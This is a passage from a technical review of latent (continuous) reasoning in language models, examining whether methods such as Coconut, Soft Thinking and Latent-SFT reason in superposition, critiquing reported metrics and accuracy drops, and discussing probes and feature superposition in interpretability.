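Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, argue that Coconut fails partly because its latent thoughts look nothing like the inputs the model saw in pretraining. Their method, Latent-SFT, gives each thought the same form as in Soft Thinking, a weighted average of token embeddings, but trains the model to produce useful weights:

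1. They divide a written solution into short segments, for example of two or four tokens, and insert a placeholder after each.
2. A copy of the language model reads the solution and produces a hidden vector at each placeholder. The output layer converts this vector into probabilities for all tokens, which become the weights of the latent thought.
3. They train both models so that the thoughts up to any point are enough to predict the rest of the solution.
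4. They train the language model to produce these probabilities itself, starting from the question alone. Random noise in the targets discourages it from memorising them.

On four sets of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 55.8% accuracy with Latent-SFT, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning and 27.6% for Coconut. Latent-SFT used about 10 latent thoughts, while written reasoning took about 57 tokens. Replacing the mixtures with raw hidden vectors reduced its average to 47.7%.

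A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.8% to 79.8% on MATH500 and from 17.7% to 19.2% on AIME 2024, although the AIME difference is within the margin of error. Deng and colleagues limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, and the written AIME solutions averaged about that length. The limit probably cut many of them short, which would have lowered the score for written reasoning.

Deng and colleagues tested separately whether the model follows several solutions at once, because higher accuracy with fewer steps doesn't show that it does. They had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to GSM8K problems. In a problem about 16 eggs, of which 3 are eaten and 4 go into muffins, one solution might subtract 3 and then 4, while another adds 3 and 4 first. The researchers then measured how well the latent thoughts matched each solution.

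Let $q_{s,t}$ be the probability that thought *t* gives to the tokens that solution *s* has at that point. The score of a solution is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the *T* thoughts. The scores are then converted into shares $P_s$ that add up to 1, and the effective number of solutions is the exponential of their entropy:

$$S_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q_{s,t}, \qquad P_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_r e^{S_r}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_s P_s \ln P_s\Big).$$

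(The full formula adds a small constant inside the logarithm and counts only each thought's 100 most probable tokens.) If all the weight is on one solution, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. Deng and colleagues treat values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, to allow for solutions that begin in the same way. $N_{\text{eff}}$ exceeded this threshold on most problems, and the average was about 3 to 4.

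But a model that gives one solution much more probability than the other can also pass. Suppose two solutions have the same tokens at half the steps, and the model gives the first solution's token nine times the probability of the second's wherever they differ. The average difference between their scores is ½ ln 9, or ln 3, so the shares are ¾ and ¼, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.75.

This is because the formula averages over steps, so repeated preferences for the same solution don't compound. A path's probability is normally the product of its steps' probabilities. Over ten steps, five of them forks, the product would favour the first solution by 9⁵, or about 59,000, to 1.

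The alternative solutions could share many tokens, because Deng and colleagues removed only those that were at least 90% similar to another solution. Their threshold of 1.7 is also less conservative than they suggest. They describe it as a split of about 70% to 30%, but that split gives 1.84, and 1.7 corresponds to about 78% to 22%.

The high values could also arise without parallel reasoning. Each latent thought replaces several consecutive tokens, so it has to spread its probability across them even if the model follows a single solution. Some of those numbers and symbols will also appear in other solutions. $N_{\text{eff}}$ rose when each thought replaced more tokens, which fits both explanations. To separate the two, researchers could compute the same measure for a model known to follow one solution at a time.

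### Soft tokens in reinforcement learning

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without giving it solutions to copy. During training, each reasoning step was a mixture of token embeddings, with random noise added so that repeated attempts at a problem would differ. They compared these "soft" tokens with ordinary tokens and with "fuzzy" tokens, which have the same noise but put nearly all the weight on one token.

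The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B after training on GSM8K. All the models wrote ordinary tokens during the test.

| Tokens used in training | Accuracy with one greedy attempt | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 94.1% |
| Fuzzy | 76.7% | 97.4% |
| Soft | 77.2% | 97.9% |

Across the models and datasets, the three kinds of training gave similar accuracy with one attempt, but soft and fuzzy training usually did better with 32 attempts. Butt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' reasoning was more diverse. However, the diversity is between separate attempts, each of which could follow a single line of reasoning.

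The benefit is unlikely to have come from holding several candidates, because fuzzy tokens contain almost no mixture yet worked nearly as well as soft tokens. Most of the gain probably came from the noise. The models also generally did best when they used ordinary tokens at test time, and adding soft tokens to a normally trained model didn't help. Butt and colleagues mention superposition as a motivation for their method but didn't measure whether the trained models use it.

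Other researchers also use mixtures mainly as a training aid. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses them to make a model explore more during reinforcement learning, then has it write ordinary tokens. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends soft tokens with the correct written tokens to improve fine-tuning on written reasoning. Neither method depends on a model holding several candidates when it solves a problem.

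### Why the results don't directly conflict

The negative studies changed or removed a mixture or latent thought and checked whether the model's computation or answer changed. Deng and colleagues instead measured how closely token probabilities matched alternative solutions. Both conclusions could be right for the models tested, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test Latent-SFT.

Whether a model reasons in superposition also depends on the definition. A Latent-SFT thought represents a distribution over many tokens, so it arguably meets the definition that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use if those tokens are competing continuations. Evidence that later steps use more than one of them would be more convincing. Researchers could take a thought at a point where two solutions diverge and remove the tokens that belong only to the first. If the model had been carrying both solutions, it should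 become much less able to continue the first but still be able to continue the second. Repeating the test with the second solution's tokens would show whether the model had been using both.

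## Do models trained from scratch reason in superposition?

Small transformers trained from scratch on graph puzzles probably reason in superposition if they are shallow and wide. Their latent thoughts contain several nodes, and the next step follows arrows from more than one of them. The evidence is much weaker for models with 8 or 12 layers. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without latent thoughts, but this drop exaggerates how much the models need them. All these networks learned only puzzles, not general text, and none of the experiments tested for feature superposition.

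### What a two-layer model's thoughts contain

Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can search in parallel, then tested whether training produces one that does. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 2 layers, 768 dimensions and 8 attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side). They used ProsQA puzzles with solutions of three or four steps, 14,785 for training and 419 for testing, and represented each node as a single token.

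They also changed Coconut's training. In stage *i*, the model computes *i* latent thoughts and is then trained to predict only the *i*-th node on the correct path, not the rest of the written solution. Once the stages have covered the whole path, the model learns to give the answer after one latent thought per step.

This model solved nearly all the test puzzles. The same network solved about 75% when it wrote out its reasoning or answered immediately, and a 12-layer network that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of a search, since this comparison didn't include pause tokens, which had accounted for most of Coconut's advantage in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

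The contents of the thoughts are more informative. Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each thought with the embedding of every node in the puzzle. The averages over three training runs were:

| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable in this many steps | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| All reachable nodes | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
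| Frontier: exactly this many steps away | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Next node on the correct path | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The first thought clearly contains several nodes. The hand-built transformer's thoughts weight nodes evenly, but the trained model's thoughts give more weight to the frontier and mostly drop older nodes. They also give increasing preference to the correct path. If the frontier had four nodes, the three wrong ones would average 4.7 in the first thought but about −0.1 in the fourth, no higher than some unreachable nodes. The fourth thought may therefore contain only one real candidate, which would not meet Gu and Fu's definition of superposition. This narrowing makes sense because the fourth node in a four-step puzzle is the answer, which is one of two options given in the question.

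The early thoughts would spread some probability across several nodes even without a parallel search, because the model learned to predict the *i*-th node from the same vector that serves as the *i*-th thought. If the model can't determine which of several neighbours is on the correct path, its best prediction divides the probability among them. The spread shows a search only if the next step uses more than one of those neighbours.

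The attention pattern suggests that the trained model does. While the model computed its second thought, an edge leaving a frontier node received an average attention of 1.00, summed over the eight heads, compared with 0.03 for an edge whose source was out of reach. The edge on the correct path received 1.72. The model therefore followed several branches but gave more weight to the correct one. In the first layer, each edge marker attended almost entirely to its own source and target, as in the hand-built transformer.

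### Why training keeps several candidates

The model was trained on only one correct path for each puzzle, so it isn't obvious why its thoughts should contain other nodes. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain why they do using a simplified version of the model. They assume that token embeddings are perpendicular and that the first layer already copies each arrow's source and target to its edge marker. The second layer contains only attention, without the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. They also average over all ways of relabelling the nodes.

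The second layer then has only one number to learn for this step, μ, which they call the index-matching logit. It sets how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start at nodes it contains. If the current thought contains *K* nodes with equal weights, the reading of node *v* in the next thought is

$$\beta_v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,\big(s_v + \mu\, r_v\big),$$

where $s_v$ is 1 if the current thought already contains *v* and 0 otherwise, and $r_v$ is the number of arrows into *v* from nodes in the current thought. At μ = 0, no new node gets any weight. Any positive μ adds every node that is one step further on, and nothing beyond.

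A softmax turns these readings into probabilities $P_v$, and training raises the probability of the next node on the correct path, $v^*$. The rate at which μ changes is proportional to

$$r_{v^*} - \sum_v P_v\, r_v.$$

This is the number of arrows into the correct node minus the average number into all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Raising μ shifts probability towards nodes with more incoming arrows. That helps while the correct node has more than the average, and μ stops changing when the two are equal.

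Suppose Rex is a dax and a fep, every dax is a wug and a zug, and every fep is a zug. The graph also has two other nodes, "blicket" and "gorple". The current thought contains "Rex", "dax" and "fep", so "wug" has one incoming arrow and "zug" has two. If "wug" is the correct next node, μ settles at about 1.15, and the model gives 23% of the probability to "zug" and 12% to "wug". At μ = 10, "zug" would get nearly 99%, and the loss would be much higher. This simple model keeps both candidates because the number of arrows is its only clue, and relying too heavily on a poor clue increases the loss.

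Zhu and colleagues prove that μ stays finite whenever some other node has more incoming arrows than the correct one. Otherwise, μ grows without limit. This growth does no harm when each new node has one incoming arrow, because the nodes still get equal weights. The balance that keeps μ finite should also hold in a mixture of puzzles, as long as the correct node sometimes has fewer incoming arrows than another.

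A loss that accepts any reachable node does not preserve the mixture in this model. It rewards the total probability on those nodes, regardless of how the model divides it, so μ grows without limit and the nodes with the most arrows dominate the mixture. An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that this result depends on the exact loss. They trained the model to predict a randomly chosen frontier node at each step, which penalises it for giving any frontier node too little probability. Accuracy was again nearly perfect, and the thoughts resembled those of the model trained on correct paths.

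To test the theory, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with standard softmax attention and shuffled node labels, which reached 96.2% accuracy. As a stand-in for μ, they measured the difference between the attention scores of arrows leaving frontier nodes and those of other arrows. This difference rose during the first stage and levelled off near 60 after about 125 passes through the data, but kept rising under a variant of the loss that accepts any reachable node. After the first stage, the model learned the second thought much faster than the first, and the same attention pattern appeared in its third and fourth thoughts before it had trained on that many, which suggests it had learned one search step that it could repeat.

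The levelling off fits the theory, but we can infer little from it about how the candidates share the weight. If these scores go directly into the softmax, a difference of 60 gives frontier arrows practically all the attention, and the mixture depends on the score differences among those arrows. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that each stage starts with equal weights, while the formula above produces unequal ones. In the hand-built transformer, a thresholding step evened them out, but the simplified model omits that step.

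The model can answer correctly even when nodes have unequal weights. In the simplified model, a node's score as the answer is *A* times its weight in the last thought, plus *B* if the question names it as an option. Suppose the correct answer has weight 0.2, another reached node has 0.5, and the wrong option has 0. With *A* = 10 and *B* = 5, their scores are 7, 5 and 5. Training increases both *A* and *B*, and their ratio approaches the one that gives the correct answer an equal lead over both rivals, as in this example. In the real network, the effects corresponding to *A* and *B* rose quickly and levelled off after about five passes through the data.

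### What the 13.8% score means

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer model, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, and read its thoughts with the logit lens. In the intermediate steps of four-step puzzles, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. The distribution changed from one thought to the next, whereas in the fine-tuned GPT-2 the final answer dominated throughout.

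They trained another model on complete written solutions before starting Coconut. Its thoughts were slightly more concentrated on the correct node but still included the neighbours. So learning to write one step at a time doesn't by itself prevent a model from reasoning in superposition, at least when the model learns only from puzzle solutions.

Removing the latent thoughts reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% with two layers and from 96.2% to 16.0% with four. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, so random guessing should score about 50%. Because the models scored far below that, the size of the fall isn't clear evidence that they depend almost completely on their thoughts.

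The likely explanation is that the model could answer with any symbol in its vocabulary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe comparing the two options' probabilities only for the fine-tuned models, and Zhu and colleagues, whose set-up they followed, define the answer as the most probable token overall. This would also explain why an 8-layer model with only 8 dimensions scored 24.6% *with* its latent thoughts. Guessing between two options would hardly ever score that low over a few hundred puzzles.

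The simplified model shows how this could happen. Without latent thoughts, the last vector before the answer contains only the starting node, Rex, with weight 1. With *A* = 10 and *B* = 5, Rex scores 10 and each option scores 5, so the model answers "Rex". It would get every puzzle wrong, mainly because it never learned to answer without latent thoughts.

Comparing only the two options could raise the 13.8% but not lower it, since a correct answer that beats every other symbol also beats the wrong option. The increase could be large, because the two-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained to answer immediately got about 75%, which shows that many of these puzzles can be solved without a search. The thoughts add about 45 percentage points if the model without them is guessing between the two options, and about 20 if it does as well as the model trained to answer immediately. Both are large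 effects, but much smaller than the reported 81 points.

The 13.8% also comes from an unusually low run. Three other two-layer runs averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% (standard deviation 8.4 points) without.

### Deeper models rely less on their thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the number of layers and drew conflicting conclusions from the results. In the main text, they state that removing the latent thoughts greatly reduces accuracy at every depth, and that making a model deeper doesn't lead it to learn shortcuts. But in their main results, the 12-layer model scored 61.6% with its latent thoughts and 63.0% without them. They also warn in the introduction that overly large models are more likely to learn shortcuts, and say in the appendix that deeper models can find the answer without latent thoughts.

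The averages and standard deviations over three runs support the appendix:

| Layers | Dimensions | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% ± 0.9 | 30.9% ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 768 | 96.9% ± 1.2 | 33.2% ± 25.0 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% ± 4.9 | 39.7% ± 20.8 |
| 8 | 768 | 83.4% ± 2.5 | 67.9% ± 5.5 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% ± 4.3 | 73.2% ± 1.4 |
| 12 | 768 | 71.7% ± 8.8 | 54.4% ± 23.4 |
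| 12 | 320 | 72.4% ± 7.1 | 70.0% ± 6.3 |

At 768 dimensions, removing the thoughts lowers accuracy by about 65 percentage points in 2-layer models, 64 in 4-layer models, 15 in 8-layer models and 17 in 12-layer models. The 12-layer difference has a standard deviation of 27 points, so at least one of the three runs gained less than 2 points from its thoughts. One of the 4-layer models scored 61.8% without thoughts, which means the other two must have averaged about 19%.

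The contents of the thoughts also changed with depth. On three-step puzzles, the thoughts of the 2- and 4-layer models moved from node to node, while in the 8- and 12-layer models the final answer appeared early, without the intermediate nodes. This resembles the shortcut in the fine-tuned GPT-2, except that the deep models trained from scratch were much less accurate. Without thoughts, they were no more accurate than the two-layer network trained to answer immediately, which scored roughly 75%. The deep models seem to have learned a poor shortcut and only part of the search, perhaps because this training procedure works badly for deep networks.

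The cause seems to be depth, not the number of parameters. The models with 2 layers and 768 dimensions, 4 layers and 544, 8 layers and 384, and 12 layers and 320 each have about 15 million parameters, yet they rely on their thoughts to very different extents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read this comparison as showing that wide, shallow models do better than narrow, deep ones. But at 8 and 12 layers, the narrow and wide models in the table had almost the same accuracy with thoughts, which suggests that the extra layers caused most of the difference.

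### How much width does the search need?

Width matters more in shallow models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained 2- and 4-layer models with 8 to 768 dimensions:

| Dimensions | 2 layers, with thoughts | 2 layers, without | 4 layers, with thoughts | 4 layers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.8% | 40.6% | 35.3% | 35.1% |
| 16 | 57.5% | 54.9% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| 32 | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.9% | 53.2% |
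| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 60.4% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% | 90.5% | 32.7% |
| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% | 96.2% | 16.0% |

Accuracy with thoughts rose by 25 points in the 2-layer models and 29 points in the 4-layer models when the number of dimensions increased from 128 to 384. Below that range, the thoughts made little difference, and adding layers didn't make up for having too few dimensions. A 12-layer model with 64 dimensions reached only 68.3%.

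The scores without thoughts follow no clear pattern. In the 2-layer models, they are 60.6%, 27.2%, 57.8% and 32.0%. They probably depend partly on which symbol each model produces when its usual input is missing. This is another reason not to treat the size of the drop as a measure of how much a model searches.

The jump comes at a higher width than the number of symbols alone requires. Forty perpendicular directions fit in 64 dimensions, but the hand-built transformer also has two temporary stores, so it would need 120 dimensions, plus some for positions. A 128-dimensional model barely has enough. Trained models don't have to use this layout, so the match could be a coincidence. Width also changes the size of the attention heads. If every model had eight heads, each head had 16 dimensions at a width of 128 and 48 at a width of 384. Narrow models might also have needed different training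 settings.

### Enough dimensions for every symbol

Success on these puzzles doesn't show that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The 768-dimensional models had about 19 dimensions for each of their 40 symbols, more than enough to represent each symbol separately.

Only the models with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions had too few for 40 perpendicular directions. None of them scored above 62%, and their thoughts improved accuracy by at most 2.6 points. All the successful searches took place in models with enough dimensions to give each symbol its own perpendicular direction. This doesn't prove that feature superposition prevents a search, since models with 64 dimensions also had enough and still did badly. The wider models may also represent features other than the symbols, such as the arrows and their positions in the text, and some of those could overlap.

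## Why do fine-tuned and from-scratch models differ?

Pretraining may stop fine-tuned models from reasoning in superposition (which is distinct from feature superposition), but nobody has shown that it does. The difference could also arise because the puzzles let a model answer without using its latent thoughts, or because researchers train the two kinds of model differently. Several experiments have kept the pretrained weights and changed the task or the training, and some of these changes made models depend heavily on their latent thoughts.

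### Does next-token training teach commitment?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining trains a model to commit to one token, because every input and every prediction target is a single token. They tested this on Pythia-1B, which was pretrained on general text and has public checkpoints from throughout its training. They picked *k* tokens at random, gave the model the equal-weight average of their embeddings, and used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer.

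In the trained model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers for every value of *k*. In a copy with random weights, entropy stayed close to its maximum in every layer. Across checkpoints, the last layer's entropy started near the maximum and fell gradually as the model trained on more text. The fall therefore comes from training, not the architecture.

The fall in entropy may have nothing to do with mixtures. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.8 nats, while an output split equally among ten candidates would have only 2.3. The random network's entropy is high because it hasn't learned to predict the next token, not because it preserves ten candidates. Entropy falls as any model learns to predict text, even when its input is an ordinary token. Tokens picked at random also aren't competing steps in an argument, so the mixture may contain nothing worth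 preserving.

Low output entropy means that the model strongly favors one next token, but the hidden vector may also represent others. Suppose a vector gives "wug" a score of 20 and "zug" a score of 15 at the output layer, and all other tokens have much lower scores. The softmax turns this difference of 5 into odds of 148 to 1 in favor of "wug", so the entropy is only 0.04 nats, even though "zug" has three quarters of the score of "wug".

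An alternative with almost no output probability disappears from the next input in Soft Thinking, but it may remain in Coconut's next input because Coconut feeds back the hidden vector itself.

Sampling results from a fine-tuned model differ from the entropy readings. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on GSM8K with a modified version of Coconut. They had it compute one latent thought and then write the rest of its solution, 100 times per problem. It produced an average of 18.75 different next steps, compared with 3.68 when the first step was written text. A pretrained model can evidently produce latent thoughts that leave many continuations open. This doesn't prove that the thought contained several candidates, since a vague vector would also lead to varied text, and majority voting over the 100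 attempts was no more accurate than with a written first step (both about 44%).

The collapse also comes too late in the network to explain the Soft Thinking results. In the tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues and in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, QwQ-32B had mostly dropped the alternatives by its middle layers, well before entropy fell.

Next-token training doesn't in itself reward committing to one token. If "wug" follows a passage 60% of the time and "zug" 40%, the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly those probabilities. The from-scratch puzzle models learned from a similar loss, with one correct node per step, and their thoughts still contained several nodes. But pretraining gives a model no practice with mixed inputs, so it might treat a mixture as a slightly distorted single token. That would explain why Soft Thinking fails without further training. It explains Coconut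 less well, because Coconut gives the model many epochs of practice with latent thoughts.

The from-scratch model that first learned to write complete solutions still had several nodes in its latent thoughts, which is further evidence against this explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues accept that next-token pretraining can't be the only factor. However, the from-scratch model had seen only puzzle solutions. In Pythia, entropy fell gradually over pretraining, so much longer training on general text could still have an effect that this model's short training didn't.

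### Can the model answer without its thoughts?

Training does little to make a model use its latent thoughts if the model can get the answer from the question alone. If it already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, its loss on that answer is 0.01, and even perfect thoughts could reduce the loss by no more than that. At a probability of 0.5, the possible reduction is 0.69. Fine-tuned models barely lose accuracy on ProsQA when researchers remove the latent thoughts, so by the end of training the thoughts have almost nothing left to improve.

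In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked when this happens. They changed one arrow in each puzzle so that the other option became correct. In the Rex puzzle, for example, "every wug is a blicket" could become "every wug is a gorple". This worked for 405 of 500 test puzzles. They then measured how often a model switched to the new answer after answering the original puzzle correctly.

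The accuracy of GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut rose from 72.8% to 90.6% between epochs 11 and 20, as the number of latent thoughts went from two to three. Over the same period, the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The same drop occurred in two more training runs when the third thought was introduced. By the end, the model was still right on 97% of puzzles after edits that left the answer unchanged, but on only 21% after edits that changed it.

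The model therefore hadn't simply learned to search the graph faster. Any search, even one completed in a single pass through the model's layers, would follow the edit. The edited puzzles connect two families of names that ProsQA normally keeps apart, but a model that wrote out its reasoning still followed 72.5% of the edits, while a model trained to give only the answer followed 0.3%. The answer-only model must have been relying on some other cue in the puzzles, which this test doesn't identify.

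Pretrained models do use latent thoughts on tasks where a shortcut is harder to find. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) replaced each thought with its average over many problems. With this change, the accuracy of GPT-2 trained with Coconut fell by 26 percentage points on grade-school math problems but did not fall on ProsQA or ProntoQA.

The answer format alone can produce this difference. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two versions of the GSM8K problems, one requiring a numerical answer and the other offering two options. They replaced all the latent thoughts with noise at different points in training. As training went on, the noise changed more answers in the numerical version and fewer in the two-option version. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone can't explain why one came to rely on its thoughts and the other didn't.

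The deeper models trained from scratch also seemed to learn a shortcut, so a shortcut doesn't require pretraining. But these results only show whether a model uses its thoughts, which is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning in superposition.

### Differences in training

The two kinds of model also differ in much more than their starting weights. The table compares the fine-tuned GPT-2 with the two-layer from-scratch model that shows the clearest signs of a search.

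| | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | From-scratch model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained on general text | Random |
| Layers | 12 | 2 |
| Vocabulary | About 50,000 tokens | 40 symbols |
| Names in the puzzle | Usually several tokens each | One symbol each |
| Curriculum | Replaces written steps with thoughts, one at a time | Adds one thought at a time, usually with no written solution |
| Training target at each stage | All the remaining steps and the answer | The next node only, then the answer at the end |
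| Scoring without thoughts | Compares the two options | Apparently takes the most probable symbol |

The vocabulary affects how easily a vector can represent several nodes. In an example from Cui and colleagues, GPT-2 splits "gerpus" into "ger", "p" and "us". A from-scratch model can represent two nodes by adding two directions. If GPT-2 combines the pieces of two names, it also has to represent which pieces belong together. It could learn a single direction for each whole name, but the logit lens would probably miss that direction because it only shows tokens.

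The training target may matter even more. When Zhu and colleagues train a model from scratch, the next-node target directly shapes each thought into a distribution over nodes. Standard Coconut training scores only the text after the thoughts, so it doesn't directly train them to look like a list of nodes under the logit lens, whatever they contain.

The standard target also includes the answer at every stage, so the model practices predicting it with fewer and fewer written steps, which may be how it learns the shortcut. Without the staged training, GPT-2 was hardly better at answering immediately than the two-layer network trained from scratch, although the two models' puzzles and vocabularies weren't identical. Pretraining alone gave GPT-2 no obvious advantage.

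Cui and colleagues tested the effect of the training procedure by fine-tuning GPT-2 on ProsQA with two changes. One was to keep mixing in examples from earlier stages. The other was to make the model predict only the next step in the early stages, as the from-scratch models do, instead of the whole remaining solution. They then added strong noise to the latent thoughts:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
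|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Earlier examples mixed in | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 89.0% for standard Coconut with noise.) Either change alone had little effect, but together they made the model depend on its thoughts. The starting weights, vocabulary and puzzles were the same in every row, so pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning to rely on latent thoughts.

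The drop to 4.4% overstates how much the thoughts contribute, since guessing between the two options would score 50%. The noise vectors were also over a hundred times as long as a typical latent thought, which could disrupt a model in other ways, although the standard model coped with them. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained model's thoughts contained several nodes. This would be fairly easy to test, and a positive result would be strong evidence that pretraining isn't the obstacle.

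Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, also changed the curriculum while starting from pretrained GPT-2. Under the standard curriculum, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on graph puzzles from 98.0% to 97.8%. When they drew examples from other stages 30% of the time, removing the thoughts lowered it from 96.0% to 91.8%. This result is close to what Cui and colleagues found when they only mixed in earlier examples.

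### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, which would be to train two copies of the same network on the same puzzles, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Both copies would use the same tokens, curriculum and scoring.

The network should probably have only two layers, because deeper from-scratch models rely less on their thoughts and often train badly. Researchers would therefore have to pretrain a two-layer model on general text. Both copies could use the full text vocabulary, with an existing one-token word naming each node. Randomly reassigning these words in every puzzle would keep their meanings from helping. A third copy could start from the pretrained weights after shuffling the values within each matrix. This would show whether any difference comes from what the model learned in pretraining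 or just from the size of its weights.

The puzzles should rule out as many shortcuts as possible. Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, built a suitable task from a random 20-node tree and a copy with the nodes renamed. The correct option is in the same tree as the starting node, and the wrong option is the matching node in the other tree. Both options have the same depth and number of arrows, so only the path from the starting node distinguishes them. A two-layer model that had to answer immediately scored 48.3%, no better than chance. With latent thoughts and a curriculum of increasingly distant targets, the same network reached 99.9%, although its training did not specify what the thoughts should contain.

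All of these models started from random weights, so the task still needs to be tested on a pretrained network. A model that can see the options could also solve the task without superposition. Each node in a tree has only one incoming arrow, so the model could trace an option back to the start, one node at a time. Gatmiry and colleagues hid the options in 75% of training examples to stop the model from copying one of them. Showing the options only *after* the latent thoughts, in every example, would prevent backward tracing more completely, because the model wouldn't know which node to trace back from.

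Finally, the researchers would train each copy with both kinds of target, the next node only and the whole remaining solution. They could then repeat everything on ordinary ProsQA, where a shortcut is available. The three explanations predict different results:

- If pretraining is the obstacle, the pretrained copy should hold fewer candidates than the random one, even with no shortcut and the same target.
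- If shortcuts are responsible, both copies should search on the new puzzles, and the pretrained one should stop searching on ProsQA.
- If the training target is responsible, the results should depend on the target and hardly at all on the starting weights.

More than one of these could turn out to be true, which is why the experiment has to vary all three.

Reading the latent thoughts with the logit lens wouldn't be enough to measure the result. Aswal and colleagues replaced Coconut's latent thoughts with learned pause tokens, which pass nothing from one step to the next, and GPT-2's predictions still showed the pattern that had suggested a breadth-first search. A better test would be to remove one node from a latent thought and check whether the next thought loses only the nodes that follow from it. Researchers should also score every model by comparing the two options, and repeat each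 run several times because from-scratch results vary a lot.

The closest existing comparison is in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which applied the same curriculum to models from two starting points. One was the standard GPT-2 or Qwen-3 checkpoint, which the paper calls "scratch", and the other had been through further large-scale training. The extra training lowered accuracy on GSM8K and ProsQA but raised it on Countdown, which was trained without a curriculum. The paper suggests that the curriculum may conflict with how the earlier training had organised the model's hidden vectors. So starting weights can affect how well latent reasoning works, but both starting points were pretrained, and the comparison measured only accuracy.

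## What does superposition mean for reading a model's internals?

Both kinds of superposition make it easy to confuse what researchers can decode from a model with what the model uses. Under feature superposition, a neuron rarely stands for one feature, a linear probe can miss a feature that is present, and a successful probe can find one that the model never uses. Similarly, researchers can decode a latent thought as a correct step in a calculation when it has no effect on the answer, whether or not the thought holds several candidates. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden vectors as well as read them.

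### Neurons and failed probes

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that shows why reading neurons one at a time fails. The layer computes whether both features in each pair are active. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are active.

Suppose one neuron takes input from the features "French", "dog", "code" and "sport". It is active when any two of them are present, as in French text about dogs or code about sport, so its top examples look unrelated. The layer as a whole still represents whether each pair of features is present, but even a correct description of every neuron would miss this. You can tell whether a text is in French and mentions a dog by averaging all the neurons that take input from both features. Their other inputs differ, so if few features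 are active, the false alarms mostly average out.

A linear probe solves this problem by looking for a direction instead of a neuron. But a failed linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent, because the feature may need a nonlinear readout, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension.

A more powerful probe might find the feature, but it might also compute the feature itself. For example, if a layer represents "French" and "dog" separately, a nonlinear probe can learn to detect when exactly one of them is present, even if the model never compares the two.

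### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Even a linear probe can find something the model never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable, if the layer is wide enough and few features are active at once.

Their readout needs only the signs of the weights. Take two features, A and B, and suppose that each neuron has no bias and draws its weights on them independently from a standard normal distribution. Sort the neurons into those whose two weights have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If no other features are active, the average activity in each group is:

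| Active features | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

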